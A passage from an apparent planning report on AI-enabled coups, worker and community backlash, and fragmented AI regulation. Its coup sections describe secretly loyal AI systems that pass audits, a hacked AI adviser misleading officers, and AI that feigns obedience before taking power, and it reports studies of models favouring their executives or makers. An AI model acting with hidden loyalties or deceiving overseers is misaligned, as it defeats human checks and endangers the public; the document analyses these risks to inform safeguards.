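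Insiders could also use secretly loyal AI systems, which appear to serve the institution that uses them while working for someone else. A plotter then doesn't have to persuade an army to change sides, because the army has already deployed the plotter's systems. Davidson and colleagues are especially concerned that AI systems that help build later ones could pass the loyalty on, in which case a check at the time of purchase might come too late. They thought that anyone trying to create a secretly loyal system in 2025 would need to do a lot of technical work and would probably get caught. They expected it to become easier, but were unsure whether detection methods would keep up.

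The third is exclusive access to powerful capabilities. A plotter normally needs strategists, engineers and hackers, any of whom could expose the plot. To estimate how much of this labour AI could supply, Davidson and colleagues cite a projection that the largest AI company could command about 10²³ computing operations per second by 2030. Estimates for the human brain run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷, so the company could have between a million and ten billion AI workers if AI uses computation as efficiently as a brain does. This range is too wide to support much more than the claim that the number would be very large.

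Exclusive access to AI could also help plotters without replacing any soldiers. In one scenario, most officers rely on the same AI adviser. A few plotters hack it and use it to tell all the officers at once that the coup has broad support and has all but succeeded. Each officer still decides what to do based on what they expect the others to do, but the plotters now control those expectations. This requires much less automation than a robot army, so it could happen sooner.

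The three factors reinforce each other. A company leader whose AI staff obey only him could have them build secret loyalties into other systems without any employee knowing, and an advantage in capabilities would make those loyalties harder for auditors to detect.

### Heads of government, officers and company leaders

A head of government already has lawful authority and often formal command of the army. When such a leader seizes powers that the constitution gives to others, political scientists call it a self-coup. This can happen slowly, as the leader uses AI to enforce laws selectively against opponents, replaces officials in bodies such as electoral commissions, and wins emergency powers during a war or disaster. Each measure may look legal, and the seizure may have no clear starting date.

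Insiders can also seize control suddenly. South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024. Protesters gathered at once, the National Assembly voted the decree down, and the president's impeachment and arrest followed, as OpEdNews' *The Coup This Time* (2026) recounts. The president had the authority to issue the decree but couldn't make it last. Obedient machines would help a future leader keep such a decree in force.

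A military officer has direct control of some armed force but needs the rest of the army to stand aside. Automation would help an officer most if one command post directed many autonomous weapons. Davidson and colleagues therefore want orders to pass through several human officers, or to require the approval of several people. An officer may also take advantage of a crisis someone else started. In Madagascar in 2025, an elite army unit removed the president after a mass uprising. A planner would classify the uprising and the removal as two separate but linked events.

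The leader of an AI company has no army and no legal claim to one, so this route takes more steps. The leader could gain control through systems that the state buys, through hacking, or by converting an industrial base to weapons production. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on AI that companies use internally, describes an executive and a few trusted researchers who get unrestricted access to their company's next system and gradually use it to gain power. It also covers an unintentional version, in which a government comes to depend on advanced AI for critical operations. This dependence is an initial condition for a seizure of control, but it becomes one only if somebody exploits it.

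If a government merged all advanced AI development into one national project, the project's director would be both a government official and a laboratory chief. Davidson and colleagues think this could raise the risk of a coup considerably. The project might also reduce competitive pressure and make it harder for foreign spies to steal AI models, so they would accept it, but only if other risks made it necessary.

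### Takeover by an AI system

In all these variants, a person gives the orders. A takeover by an AI system for its own ends belongs under loss of control, even if the two look similar from outside. Chin compares a sudden AI takeover with the 1973 Chilean coup, in which the army overthrew President Salvador Allende. Only humans carried out that coup, but Chin thinks an AI agent with its own aims could conceivably organise a similar one by coordinating people remotely.

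To tell a seizure of control by insiders from one by the AI itself, an investigator has to ask whose purpose the system serves. If drones surround a parliament because a general ordered them to, removing the general's authority over them may end the crisis. If nobody gave the order, responders have to stop the drones themselves. The answer may change over time. Davidson and colleagues point out that a plotter could stage a coup with AI systems that only pretend to be obedient, and the coup might succeed until those systems took power from the plotter.

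### Objections

Critics can reply that armies, courts and legislatures exist to prevent such a seizure, that armies test equipment before they rely on it, and that an AI system could refuse unlawful orders. Davidson and colleagues agree that armies will be cautious, but expect competition with other states, or an actual war, to rush them. They also doubt that "obey the law" is a sufficient instruction, because in a constitutional crisis the authorities disagree about what the law is. Someone would have to settle the question for the systems, and if every military system deferred to a committee of judges, the judges could stage a coup. Today an army would probably ignore a supreme court that claimed the powers of government, but the human discretion that protects the constitution in this way is hard to write down as a rule.

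Rival companies may offer better protection. If several developers have similar systems, each can examine the others' products, and no plotter is the only one with good AI advice. Davidson and colleagues accept that a single dominant project would be much more dangerous, and give reasons to expect fewer competitors: training costs are rising, governments may centralise development, and the first company to automate AI research could pull far ahead. Even a few months' lead could matter if progress were fast enough. Planners can follow this dispute by tracking how many developers are near the frontier and how far ahead the leader is. Competition is less useful against a head of government, who can buy from all the companies.

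The need for physical force is a more serious difficulty, since someone has to occupy buildings and arrest ministers. Davidson and colleagues answer that partial automation of the army might be enough, because coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when these could keep other units from intervening. A plotter could also hack machines that the army already uses, or secretly build new ones. Building them secretly is the least convincing route. Replacing workers with robots would leave fewer potential informants, but the factories would still need land, materials and electricity, which outsiders could notice. The need for force is a bigger obstacle for a company leader than for a president, who already commands soldiers and police and may need AI only to win elections, find loopholes in the law and watch opponents.

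A determined leader could also remove the safeguards first. Davidson and colleagues reply that some are difficult for one person to remove, such as conditions in a contract between a company and a government. They also expect many leaders to be opportunists who would seize power only if they already had the means. If so, modest safeguards could prevent a large share of attempts. The researchers do not estimate how many leaders are determined and how many are opportunists.

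### Research on loyalty and concentration

Experiments have begun to examine whether AI systems already favour particular people. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) tested eight leading models over 5,757 trials in which they made investment recommendations for a fictional company. The recommendations tended to favour the personal interests of the chief executive to whom the model reported, though nobody had told it to favour them. Slanting investment advice is far less serious than helping with a coup, and a model might still refuse a plainly illegal request. But the result suggests that a system's place in an organisation can produce some loyalty to a superior without anyone plotting to create it.

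Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, report that some AI systems play down controversies about the companies that made them more than controversies about other companies. Some developers have published principles that reject such favouritism, so a stated rule is weak evidence of how a system behaves. The bias could come from training data or a general reluctance to criticise, and doesn't imply that an executive asked for it. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that deliberately created loyalties, if narrow, can escape auditors who see only a model's answers, which supports the demand for deeper access.

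*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how power might become concentrated without a coup. If growth keeps accelerating, a small economic lead becomes proportionally larger, even when all countries follow the same growth path. When two economies each grow at 3 percent a year, the one that is a year ahead is 3 percent larger. If growth reached 100 percent a year, the same one-year lead would make it twice as large as the other. Such a lead could be lawful, and would count as an insider seizure only if someone used it to take illegitimate control.

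Surveys tend to combine insider seizure of control with unfair distribution of AI's benefits. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for example, 272 experts rated "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits" as a single risk, so planners can't use the rating as an estimate for insider seizure.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentrated power alone doesn't establish a catastrophe. An argument for one must also explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. Davidson and colleagues try to explain this with three factors, each of which disables a particular check: refusal by soldiers, inspection by auditors, or opposition from rivals who can match the plotter's abilities. Their account therefore describes a complete mechanism, though a hypothetical one.

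### How often coups happen

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) introduced a standard dataset of coups, which Powell and Thyne still update. They define a coup as an illegal and overt attempt by soldiers or other elites within the state to unseat the sitting executive, and count it as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. An earlier release listed 491 attempts since 1950, of which 245 succeeded. Over roughly 12,000 country-years, this gives about a 4 percent chance of an attempt in an average country and year, and a 2 percent chance of a successful coup. In the latest release, Powell and Thyne tentatively added Niger's attempt of 29 August 2026 and warned that they expect to make substantial revisions.

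These averages combine regions and periods with very different numbers of coups. Noon Post reports a slightly later count of 492 attempts, 220 of them in Africa. In the decade before 2021, the world had about one successful coup a year, but the Council on Foreign Relations counts eleven successful military takeovers in Africa alone from 2020 to late 2025. Totals also depend on how a coup is defined. The Cline Center at the University of Illinois lists 943 events between 1945 and 2019, partly because it includes attempts to overthrow any branch of a national government.

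An estimate of 4 percent a year is far too high for ordinary coups in a rich democracy. Davidson and colleagues note that mature democracies rarely see even an attempt, because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Planners would also be wrong to assume a figure near zero, because the low rate depends on the behaviour of human soldiers, which AI could make irrelevant. A long history of democracy doesn't rule out a coup either, since the Chilean coup ended 46 years of it.

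The Powell and Thyne coup dataset provides no base rate for seizures of power by company leaders. Its codebook restricts coups to the military and elites within the state apparatus, so a seizure by a company leader would not appear even if it had happened. The definition also excludes self-coups, because the sitting executive stays in place, and on that reading it excludes South Korea's martial law too. The dataset is therefore most informative about military officers and least informative about company leaders and sitting executives, whom AI might help most.

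### Signs an outsider could see

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP, 2026) explains recent coups in three layers: root factors such as weak institutions, the political dynamics that build on them, and immediate triggers. Planners could arrange their indicators similarly, from slow changes in who controls AI to orders given on the day of a coup. The early signs are more useful because policymakers have very little time once a coup is under way. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (2026) stresses how much depends on the first hours.

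The following signs come mostly from the paths that Davidson and colleagues describe. Almost all of them also have innocent explanations.

| Sign | What it could mean | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A leader demands unmonitored access to the most capable systems | Preparation for exclusive use | Faster work, or fear of lawsuits |
| AI systems that answer to one person replace the staff who develop or review AI | Removal of possible witnesses | Lower costs |
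| One developer supplies nearly all military AI | An opening for secret loyalties | That developer has the best product |
| A single office can direct many autonomous weapons | A command structure that allows a coup | Speed in wartime |
| A company hides what its internal systems can do | A concealed advantage | Trade secrets or national security |
| A government automates its electoral commission under the leader's control | Removal of a check on power | A shortage of staff |

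A planner can learn more from how someone responds to a safeguard than from the original warning sign. An executive who only wants faster work can usually accept logging and a second person's approval, while someone plotting to seize control has a strong reason to refuse both. The test is imperfect because these measures slow people down, so an impatient but honest leader may also object.

Outsiders can use these signs only if they have the relevant information. According to Davidson and colleagues, no rule in April 2025 required companies to disclose the capabilities of models they used internally. They recommend telling employees, independent auditors and legislators from all major parties what a company's systems can do, what rules the systems follow, who is using them, and with how much computing power. They also want legal protection for whistleblowers, because some of the signs in the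 table would be visible only to people AI had not yet replaced.

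## Backlash by workers, cities and communities

Backlash comes from people who have lost work, or a say in what happens around them, but can still refuse something that others need. Workers can stop working, residents can fight a building permit, and voters can remove a government. AI can weaken this power to refuse by replacing the people who might disobey an order, which benefits an insider who wants to seize control. Even angry people usually don't use the power they have, so a planner needs to know what turns a grievance into a crisis.

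### From grievance to concession or repression

In *From Mobilization to Revolution* (1978), the sociologist Charles Tilly traced collective action from people's interests through their organisation and mobilisation to their opportunity to act. Opportunity depends partly on whether the authorities repress collective action or make it easier, which Tilly called facilitation.

Suppose an insurance company in a mid-sized city replaces 2,000 claims handlers with AI. The workers have an obvious grievance, but they could blame the insurer, the AI developer, the government or a weak economy. Workers who blame the insurer may picket its offices, while those who blame the government may wait for an election. Jedlička's work on interpretation suggests that people's response at this step depends more on the explanation they believe than on the true one.

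Claims handlers then need some way to act together. Studies of nineteenth-century Europe found that protest tended to grow in stable neighbourhoods and workplaces, and seldom among the most uprooted people. The American civil rights movement also grew out of the main institutions of black communities in the South. Handlers who share an office and a union branch are therefore more likely to strike than freelancers who have never met, even if the freelancers have lost more. Mobilisation then gives the group resources such as a strike fund, a lawyer and people with time to spare.

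Once a group protests, the employer and the city have to respond. They can offer money or retraining, wait, or send in the police. A concession may end the dispute or persuade other groups that protest works. Repression may frighten people away or, as in the invented riots after the cyberattack, bring more of them onto the streets. Because each response can lead back to an earlier step, a planner can't treat the sequence as a timetable.

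Tarrow, Tilly and McAdam (2001), in *The Dynamics of Contention*, criticised models of protest that follow a single actor, including their own earlier ones. They doubted that revolutions and social movements follow general laws, so they divided large events into episodes and looked for mechanisms that recur in strikes, wars and revolutions. These include brokerage, in which activists connect groups that previously had no contact, and competition between groups that claim to lead a movement. *Mechanisms of contention reconsidered* (2010), a commentary on the book, describes how such mechanisms combine into larger processes such as radicalisation and polarisation. In the insurance example, an activist might introduce the claims handlers to residents who object to a data centre. If two organisations then competed for the same supporters, each might make bolder demands than it would alone.

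The approach suits a typology of mechanisms, but it makes prediction harder because the same mechanism can contribute to different outcomes depending on what it combines with. Tarrow and Tilly had themselves reformulated parts of the theory by 2007.

### Granovetter's thresholds

People deciding whether to strike or riot, like officers in a coup, want to know what the others will do. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, added that people have different thresholds, meaning the number or proportion of others who must join before they do. Someone with a threshold of 0 will act alone. Others wait, because the chance of arrest falls as the crowd grows, or because they have more to lose.

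Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square, each of whom will join a riot once a certain number of others are rioting. These thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 sees one rioter and joins. With two people rioting, the person with threshold 2 joins, and this continues until all 100 are rioting.

If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the first person still breaks the window, but nobody joins in, because the two most willing bystanders both want to see two others riot first. The riot ends with one participant. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51, so the two crowds would look identical in almost any survey. Granovetter pointed out that newspapers would nevertheless report the first crowd as a mob of radicals and the second as solid citizens with one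 troublemaker among them.

The general rule is short. Let *r*(*t*) be the proportion of people rioting at time *t*, and let *F*(*x*) be the proportion whose threshold is *x* or lower. Then

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*[*r*(*t*)]

and the riot stops growing when *r* = *F*(*r*). In the original crowd, *F*(0) is 1 percent, *F*(1%) is 2 percent, and the process goes on to 100 percent. In the altered crowd, *F*(1%) is still 1 percent, so it stops there.

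The model applies to any choice between two options where the advantages or disadvantages depend on how many others make the same choice. Granovetter listed strikes and voting among the examples, and expected teachers without tenure to have higher strike thresholds than teachers with it. By the same reasoning, employees on short contracts may be the last to strike over AI, even if they lose their jobs first. But the model doesn't explain where thresholds come from, and in its simplest form it assumes that everyone can see what everyone else is doing.

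It also assumes that people apply their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, relaxed this in computer simulations. Their simulated people might join a little early, hesitate after their threshold had been met, or drop out again. If *T* is a person's threshold and *L* the level of participation, both in percent, the probability of taking part at the next step is

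*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(*m*(*T* − *L*)))

where a smaller *m* means more randomness. With *m* = 0.2, one of the values they used, a person with threshold 2 who sees one rioter in a crowd of 100 has a 45 percent chance of joining. The altered crowd has two such people, so the chance that at least one of them joins at the next step is about 70 percent. A gap that stopped the riot completely in Granovetter's version is now easy to cross.

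Macy and Evtushenko found that this small amount of randomness removed most of the unpredictability in the model. It could also start a revolt in a crowd that had no instigator. If all 100 people have a threshold of 1, nobody ever acts under Granovetter's rule, although each needs only one other person to act first. With some randomness, someone acts by chance and the rest follow. The effects were stronger in larger groups.

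If each person has an exact threshold for joining a riot, one city can riot while another with the same average level of anger stays calm, so an opinion poll is little help in predicting which will riot. If people deviate slightly from their thresholds, the average becomes informative again. This result comes from simulated crowds, so it gives planners a reason to keep polling but doesn't show that polls predict unrest.

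### Why revolts come as a surprise

Planners would still struggle to forecast a revolt if people hid what they wanted. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, calls this preference falsification. People who come to dislike a government tend to keep quiet while the opposition looks weak. Each weighs the rewards and punishments for taking a public position against the discomfort of pretending. When the opposition appears to grow, those who dislike the government most start to oppose it openly, which leads others to do the same.

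In two of Kuran's numerical examples, nobody publicly supports the opposition, so an observer counting demonstrators would find none in either society. In the first, the movement can sustain itself only if people come to expect more than 50 percent support, and it then settles at 80 percent. In the second, expectations need to pass only 20 percent, and the movement then wins everybody's support. A rumour that 30 percent of people back the opposition would fade away in the first society and bring down the government in the second. Kuran measures "revolutionary potential" by subtracting the expected support needed to start the shift from the size of the shift, which gives 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 for the first and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 for the second.

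Kuran's main historical case is the Iranian revolution, which even people with good information or a great deal at stake did not foresee. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah left the country, a CIA study judged his position very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, privately doubted in the spring of 1978 that it would succeed. As late as December, his aides were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out.

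In Kuran's model, growing discontent can make a revolt possible but can't start one by itself. Something also has to change people's expectations of each other, or what they gain and lose by speaking out. Kuran cites Snyder and Tilly's study of France between 1830 and 1960, which found no correlation between collective violence and the degree of mass discontent. For a planner, rising unemployment would then be a sign that backlash has become possible, but a poor guide to when it will happen.

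Kuran's theory is hard to refute because an analyst can explain almost any surprise afterwards by saying that people had concealed their views. *Now out of Never* (1991), a later article that applies the theory to Eastern Europe in 1989, predicts that revolutions will go on surprising the world, which is also hard to refute. A fairer test would compare what people say publicly with what they say in anonymous surveys before anything happens. The theory probably applies to workplaces better than to elections. Speaking against the Shah was dangerous, but in a democracy almost anyone can complain about AI. An employee whose manager is enthusiastic about it has more reason to keep quiet.

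Concessions may also achieve less once a movement is growing quickly. In 1978 the Shah abolished the Women's Ministry and jailed some of his former ministers to satisfy the opposition. Kuran argues that the Shah could not have changed course far enough in time, and that nobody would have believed him if he had. An employer may therefore reduce opposition more by offering retraining before a layoff than by making the same offer during a strike.

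### Machine-breaking in England

The Luddites are the best-known machine-breakers, and Parliament made their attacks punishable by death. Their story illustrates how grievance can lead to revolt and then repression, but it can't show how often new machines lead to revolt, because it leaves out the towns where machines arrived and workers stayed calm.

The Swing riots are more informative because *Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) compares 9,674 parishes, most of which had no riot. Threshing, which separates grain from its husks, had provided up to half of a farm labourer's winter income. A horse-powered threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive, and a water-powered one about ten times. From August 1830 there were more than 3,000 incidents of arson, looting, machine-breaking and attacks on the authorities. Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines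 in the second half of that year alone.

Caprettini and Voth located the machines by searching 118,758 newspaper issues for advertisements that mentioned them and adding information from agricultural surveys. The probability of a riot was 26.1 percent in parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6 percent in parishes without one.

This difference could understate or overstate the machines' effect. Farmers who feared a riot may have avoided buying a machine, which would hide part of its effect. One farmer in Oxfordshire had so many men needing work that he had them dig with spades instead of using a plough. Alternatively, some other local condition could have encouraged both machines and riots.

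Caprettini and Voth used soil to deal with this. Wheat was the only crop that early machines could thresh profitably, and farmers grew less of it on heavy clay. Soil therefore affected who bought a machine, but farmers could not choose it based on the risk of riots. Parishes with heavy soil resembled the others in population density, the share of people working on farms, and the amount of unrest before 1830, but they had fewer machines and fewer riots. Caprettini and Voth estimated that each additional machine led to 6.4 to 6.6 more riots between 1830 and 1832. A comparison that ignored soil gave only 0.35 to 0.39.

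The larger figure, 6.4 riots per machine, can't be right for each machine that existed. An average parish had 0.062 recorded machines, so that figure would imply about 0.4 riots per parish, more than the actual average of 0.308. The figure is probably too high because the records missed most machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of these had appeared in advertisements. If advertisements caught one machine in nine everywhere, the effect of each real machine would be roughly 0.7 riots. Planners can rely on the finding that machines caused unrest, but shouldn't reuse the 6.4 figure.

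The link between machines and riots also varied with local conditions. It was only a third as strong in the half of the parishes nearest to manufacturing centres as in the other half, probably because labourers near those centres could leave for other work. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed common land, on which labourers used to keep cows or sheep. Caprettini and Voth call these results suggestive because the soil method was too weak to use on half the parishes at a time.

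Even among parishes with a recorded machine, about three in four had no riot. The timing also fits the threshold models. Farmers had been buying more machines since 1810, but the riots came twenty years later, after bad weather, a poor harvest and news of revolutions in France and Belgium. The riots were more frequent near Elham, the Kent village where they began, which suggests that people were influenced by their neighbours' actions.

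The army ended the riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. It is less clear whether the rioters achieved anything. In an earlier draft of their study, Caprettini and Voth claimed that technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in the areas that had rioted, but they left this out of the published article. They do mention research linking the riots to the political reforms that followed. If that research is right, the rioters helped to change who could vote.

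### How far the comparison applies to AI

Caprettini and Voth call unrest over technological unemployment rare so far, and give reasons why the threshing machine was unusual. It quickly took away the main winter income of the largest group of workers in most English counties. It also created no skilled jobs for them, since horses, women and boys operated the new equipment. By comparison, the computers that replaced telephone operators affected a small part of the workforce, and more gradually.

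A planner can ask the same questions about AI. On this evidence, losing 2,000 jobs in one city is more dangerous than losing 2,000 across a country. It also matters whether displaced workers can find other work. A labourer near Manchester in 1830 could look for work in a factory, but a claims handler whose second choice is bookkeeping may find that AI is replacing bookkeepers too. Welfare could partly make up for a lack of other jobs. Jedlička thinks the European Union may absorb job losses better than other regions because of its tradition of workers' rights and social security. That is plausible, though England in 1830 also had an early welfare system, the Poor Laws, which was under increasing strain when the riots began.

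AI's effect on jobs is hard to measure for the same reasons as the effect of threshing machines. If employment falls among young people in occupations where AI can do many of the tasks, AI may be the cause, but so may high interest rates or a correction after years of rapid hiring. Researchers can compare younger and older staff in the same firm, or similar firms that adopted AI at different times, but firms choose whether to adopt it. An employer who expects a strike may hold back, as some farmers did, and a simple comparison would then understate the link between AI and unrest. Caprettini and Voth found the machines' effect on jobs only when they looked at winter separately. Winter unemployment was 7.6 percent where the machines had spread and 5.5 percent elsewhere, while summer unemployment was no different. An annual average would have hidden part of that gap, and a national average for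 all ages could hide part of AI's effect.

The public's belief that AI caused job losses may be enough to create a risk of backlash, even if the belief is wrong. The true cause matters when a government chooses a remedy, because limits on AI won't bring back jobs that disappeared for other reasons.

Jedlička lists hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage models by corrupting their training data, and strikes in the creative industries as existing forms of opposition to AI, but judges that the protests are not yet large enough to halt the spread of AI. They could grow by joining with other grievances, such as surveillance or censorship, or from expectations alone, as in a "social singularity". A hunger strike, an act of sabotage, or an attack on an executive or a data centre needs only a few very determined people, so it is weak evidence about everyone else. In Granovetter's terms, it shows that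 somebody has a threshold of 0, which was the case in both squares.

### Workers

Workers can withhold their labour, which gives them the most bargaining power while their employer still needs them. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America, the union of US film and television writers, went on strike for nearly five months, partly to demand rules on AI. The agreement that ended the strike prevented companies from requiring writers to use AI. The writers were well organised, and the studios had no adequate substitute for them. Employees have much less bargaining power if a machine can already do their work.

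Strikes could be most effective while workers expect to lose their jobs but still have them, so workers who understand this have a reason to act before their replacement is ready. Planners who wait for mass layoffs as a warning may therefore look too late. Jedlička considers skilled professionals better placed to organise than the Luddites were. These professionals may also have savings and other career options, which could make them more willing either to take a risk or to leave quietly.

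The staff of AI companies are a special case because few people can replace them, at least until AI does more of the research. If they sign a public letter calling for slower development, colleagues who had kept similar doubts to themselves can learn that they are not alone, which is the change in expectations Kuran considers decisive. Who signs is as important as how many do. Kuran's model gives people different weights, so a lieutenant stationed in the capital counts for more than a peasant in a remote region. Similarly, ten engineers who keep a training run going may have more influence than several hundred employees in sales. However, refusing to work is a much greater personal sacrifice than signing a letter, so a planner shouldn't assume that everyone who signs would also stop working.

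### Residents of a city or region

Residents usually have different grievances from workers. A data centre brings noise, uses water and a great deal of electricity, and employs few people once it is built. People nearby may fear higher bills and see little benefit. They can make it harder to build on a particular site by objecting to permits, suing, or replacing the council that approved the project, but they can't stop the company from developing AI.

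This kind of opposition needs relatively few people. A few hundred angry residents may change the mind of a small-town council, while a national government would hardly notice them. The company can respond by moving to a town that wants the tax revenue, so a local victory may only shift construction elsewhere. Opposition becomes a wider crisis if it succeeds in many places at once or reaches something that all the sites share, such as the regional electricity grid. Through brokerage, activists can connect towns that have separate complaints and turn their planning disputes into a campaign for a state-wide halt.

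It is easy to overestimate protesters' influence. When a grid operator or a state pauses approvals for new data centres, residents may have forced the decision, or engineers may have more requests for power than they can study safely. Planners can check whether the protests or the shortage came first, what reasons officials gave, and whether regions with a similar shortage but little protest also paused approvals. A pause caused by a shortage will end when there is more capacity, but one caused by opposition could continue after that or spread to places with plenty of power.

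### Voters

Voters can block AI through the law by electing candidates who promise to tax it, restrict it or protect certain jobs. This is usually the slowest route, but it can affect a whole country, and it is open to people who have no employer to strike against and no data centre nearby to oppose.

Backlash at elections should also be easier to foresee, because the date is known and the ballot is secret. Kuran defines a private preference as the position a person would take in a secret ballot, so an election reveals much of what people may hide at work. Sudden shifts are still possible. Granovetter noted that people who don't want to waste their vote may avoid a candidate who seems to have no chance, then join quickly once others do.

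An election result is harder to interpret than a strike. A candidate who opposes data centres may win because of the price of food, and voters who tell pollsters that AI worries them may care more about other issues. A referendum on AI alone would be better evidence, as would contests in which otherwise similar candidates disagree about AI. Ordinary voting isn't a crisis, but it becomes part of one if, for example, a new government suddenly closes data centres that hospitals and banks depend on, or the losing side refuses to accept the result.

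### Indicators of backlash

Each sign in the table is more likely if people are organising than if they are only dissatisfied.

| Who acts | Sign | Why it is informative | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | Unions in different industries make the same demands about AI | Somebody is connecting separate groups | Unions may copy each other's wording without planning to act together |
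| Workers | Members approve a strike fund or vote to strike over AI | They are committing money or taking a risk | A vote can be a bargaining tactic |
| Workers | Anonymous surveys show much more opposition than staff express openly | Many people may be waiting for others to move | Anonymous answers cost nothing |
| Residents | Groups from several towns share lawyers, funds or organisers | Local disputes could become a regional campaign | One national organisation may be behind all of them, with few local members |
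| Residents | Councils reject projects they had previously welcomed | Opponents have changed a decision | The developer's terms may have got worse |
| Voters | Candidates in competing parties adopt the same restrictions on AI | Politicians expect the issue to win votes | They may drop it after the election |
| Voters | People rank AI among their main reasons for choosing a candidate | The concern is strong enough to affect behaviour | A recent news story may have raised it briefly |

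Because expectations can change quickly, the most useful signs concern what people believe about each other. A survey could ask employees whether they would join a strike over AI, how many colleagues they think would join, and how many would have to join before they did. Many would answer the last question inaccurately, since few people know their own threshold. But if 60 percent say they would strike and most of them guess that only 10 percent of their colleagues would, one visible act could reveal the wider support and lead to a strike.

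## Regulatory fragmentation

Governments respond to their own voters, so backlash in one country or American state can produce AI rules that its neighbours don't share. Most of these differences don't cause a crisis. For example, if one law requires developers to report an accident within 15 days and another requires it within 72 hours, they can obey both by reporting within 72 hours.

When two laws differ, a developer can comply with both by choosing an action that both permit. If there is no such action, it can still offer different products in different places. In spring 2023, for example, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks after the country's data protection authority objected to its handling of personal data. Users elsewhere were unaffected.

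Differing rules become dangerous when AI activities and their effects can't be kept separate by jurisdiction. A developer may face contradictory duties over something it can't divide by territory, or may move risky work to the jurisdiction with the weakest rules, and the harm can spread from there. Governments may also fail to share information or act together when an incident crosses borders.

### The rules in December 2026

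| Regime | Main demands on developers | Position |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Assess and limit serious risks from the most capable models; meet stricter standards in areas such as hiring and credit | Duties for models in force; most duties for high-risk uses postponed |
| California (SB 53) | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents, usually within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
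| New York (RAISE Act) | Similar to California, but report within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois | A safety law for frontier models, the most capable ones; liability for discriminatory AI in employment | Enacted |
| US federal law | No general AI statute | Congress is considering bills |
| China | Pass a security assessment and register many public services; label AI-generated content | In force |
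| White House accord | Internal controls, outside audits and board oversight | Voluntary, since September 2026 |

The EU's Omnibus amendment, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and, for AI built into regulated products, to 2 August 2028. Fines for banned uses of AI can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For most other breaches, the limit is €15 million or 3 percent. California's limit is $1 million per violation, and New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the 3 percent limit would be €600 million, so the same lapse could cost far more in the EU.

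The laws also cover different models, though they do not conflict on this point. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, while California and New York start at 10²⁶. The developer of a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore have extra duties in the EU but none under the two state laws.

### Federal attempts to override the states

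In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which created a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws and threatened some states' broadband funding. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to bar states from regulating AI development. Under the proposal, states would keep general laws against fraud and local control over where data centres are built, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). None of the executive measures is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast notes in *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

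In June, a bipartisan draft bill proposed a three-year suspension of states' power over how companies build AI. In return, the largest developers would face independent audits every six months and penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). The bill's sponsors, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, later put the safety provisions in a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Trahan's office says this would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

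Trahan changed direction on 19 November and proposed "floor preemption", under which stricter state laws would survive and federal law would override weaker ones. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, which makes a broad ban on state rules less likely than it was in June.

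The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September, does not settle these disputes. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Each company should monitor its models, have an internal team check the controls, hire an outside auditor, and make an independent board committee responsible for getting problems fixed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord specifies no common auditor or testing method, although the companies promise to meet and develop standards. Until they do, two companies could pass audits that nobody can compare. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) asks, "Who audits the AI auditors?" The question is fair, though Desai runs a firm that sells such audits.

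### Contradictory duties

The closest thing to a contradiction so far is a dispute between Colorado and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 required companies to guard against discrimination by their systems. The FTC argues that users expect accurate output, so a company that secretly steers its model towards another goal illegally deceives them. When it announced a proposed policy statement in July, the FTC (2026) called a law like Colorado's "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme".

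Suppose a developer sells software that ranks job applicants, and its most accurate version puts few women near the top. Adjusting the ranking would reduce the risk of liability in Colorado but, on the FTC's theory, could deceive employers who expect the most accurate version. Leaving it unadjusted would avoid that deception but keep the higher risk in Colorado. National Law Review's *Caught in the Middle* describes companies as pulled in two directions.

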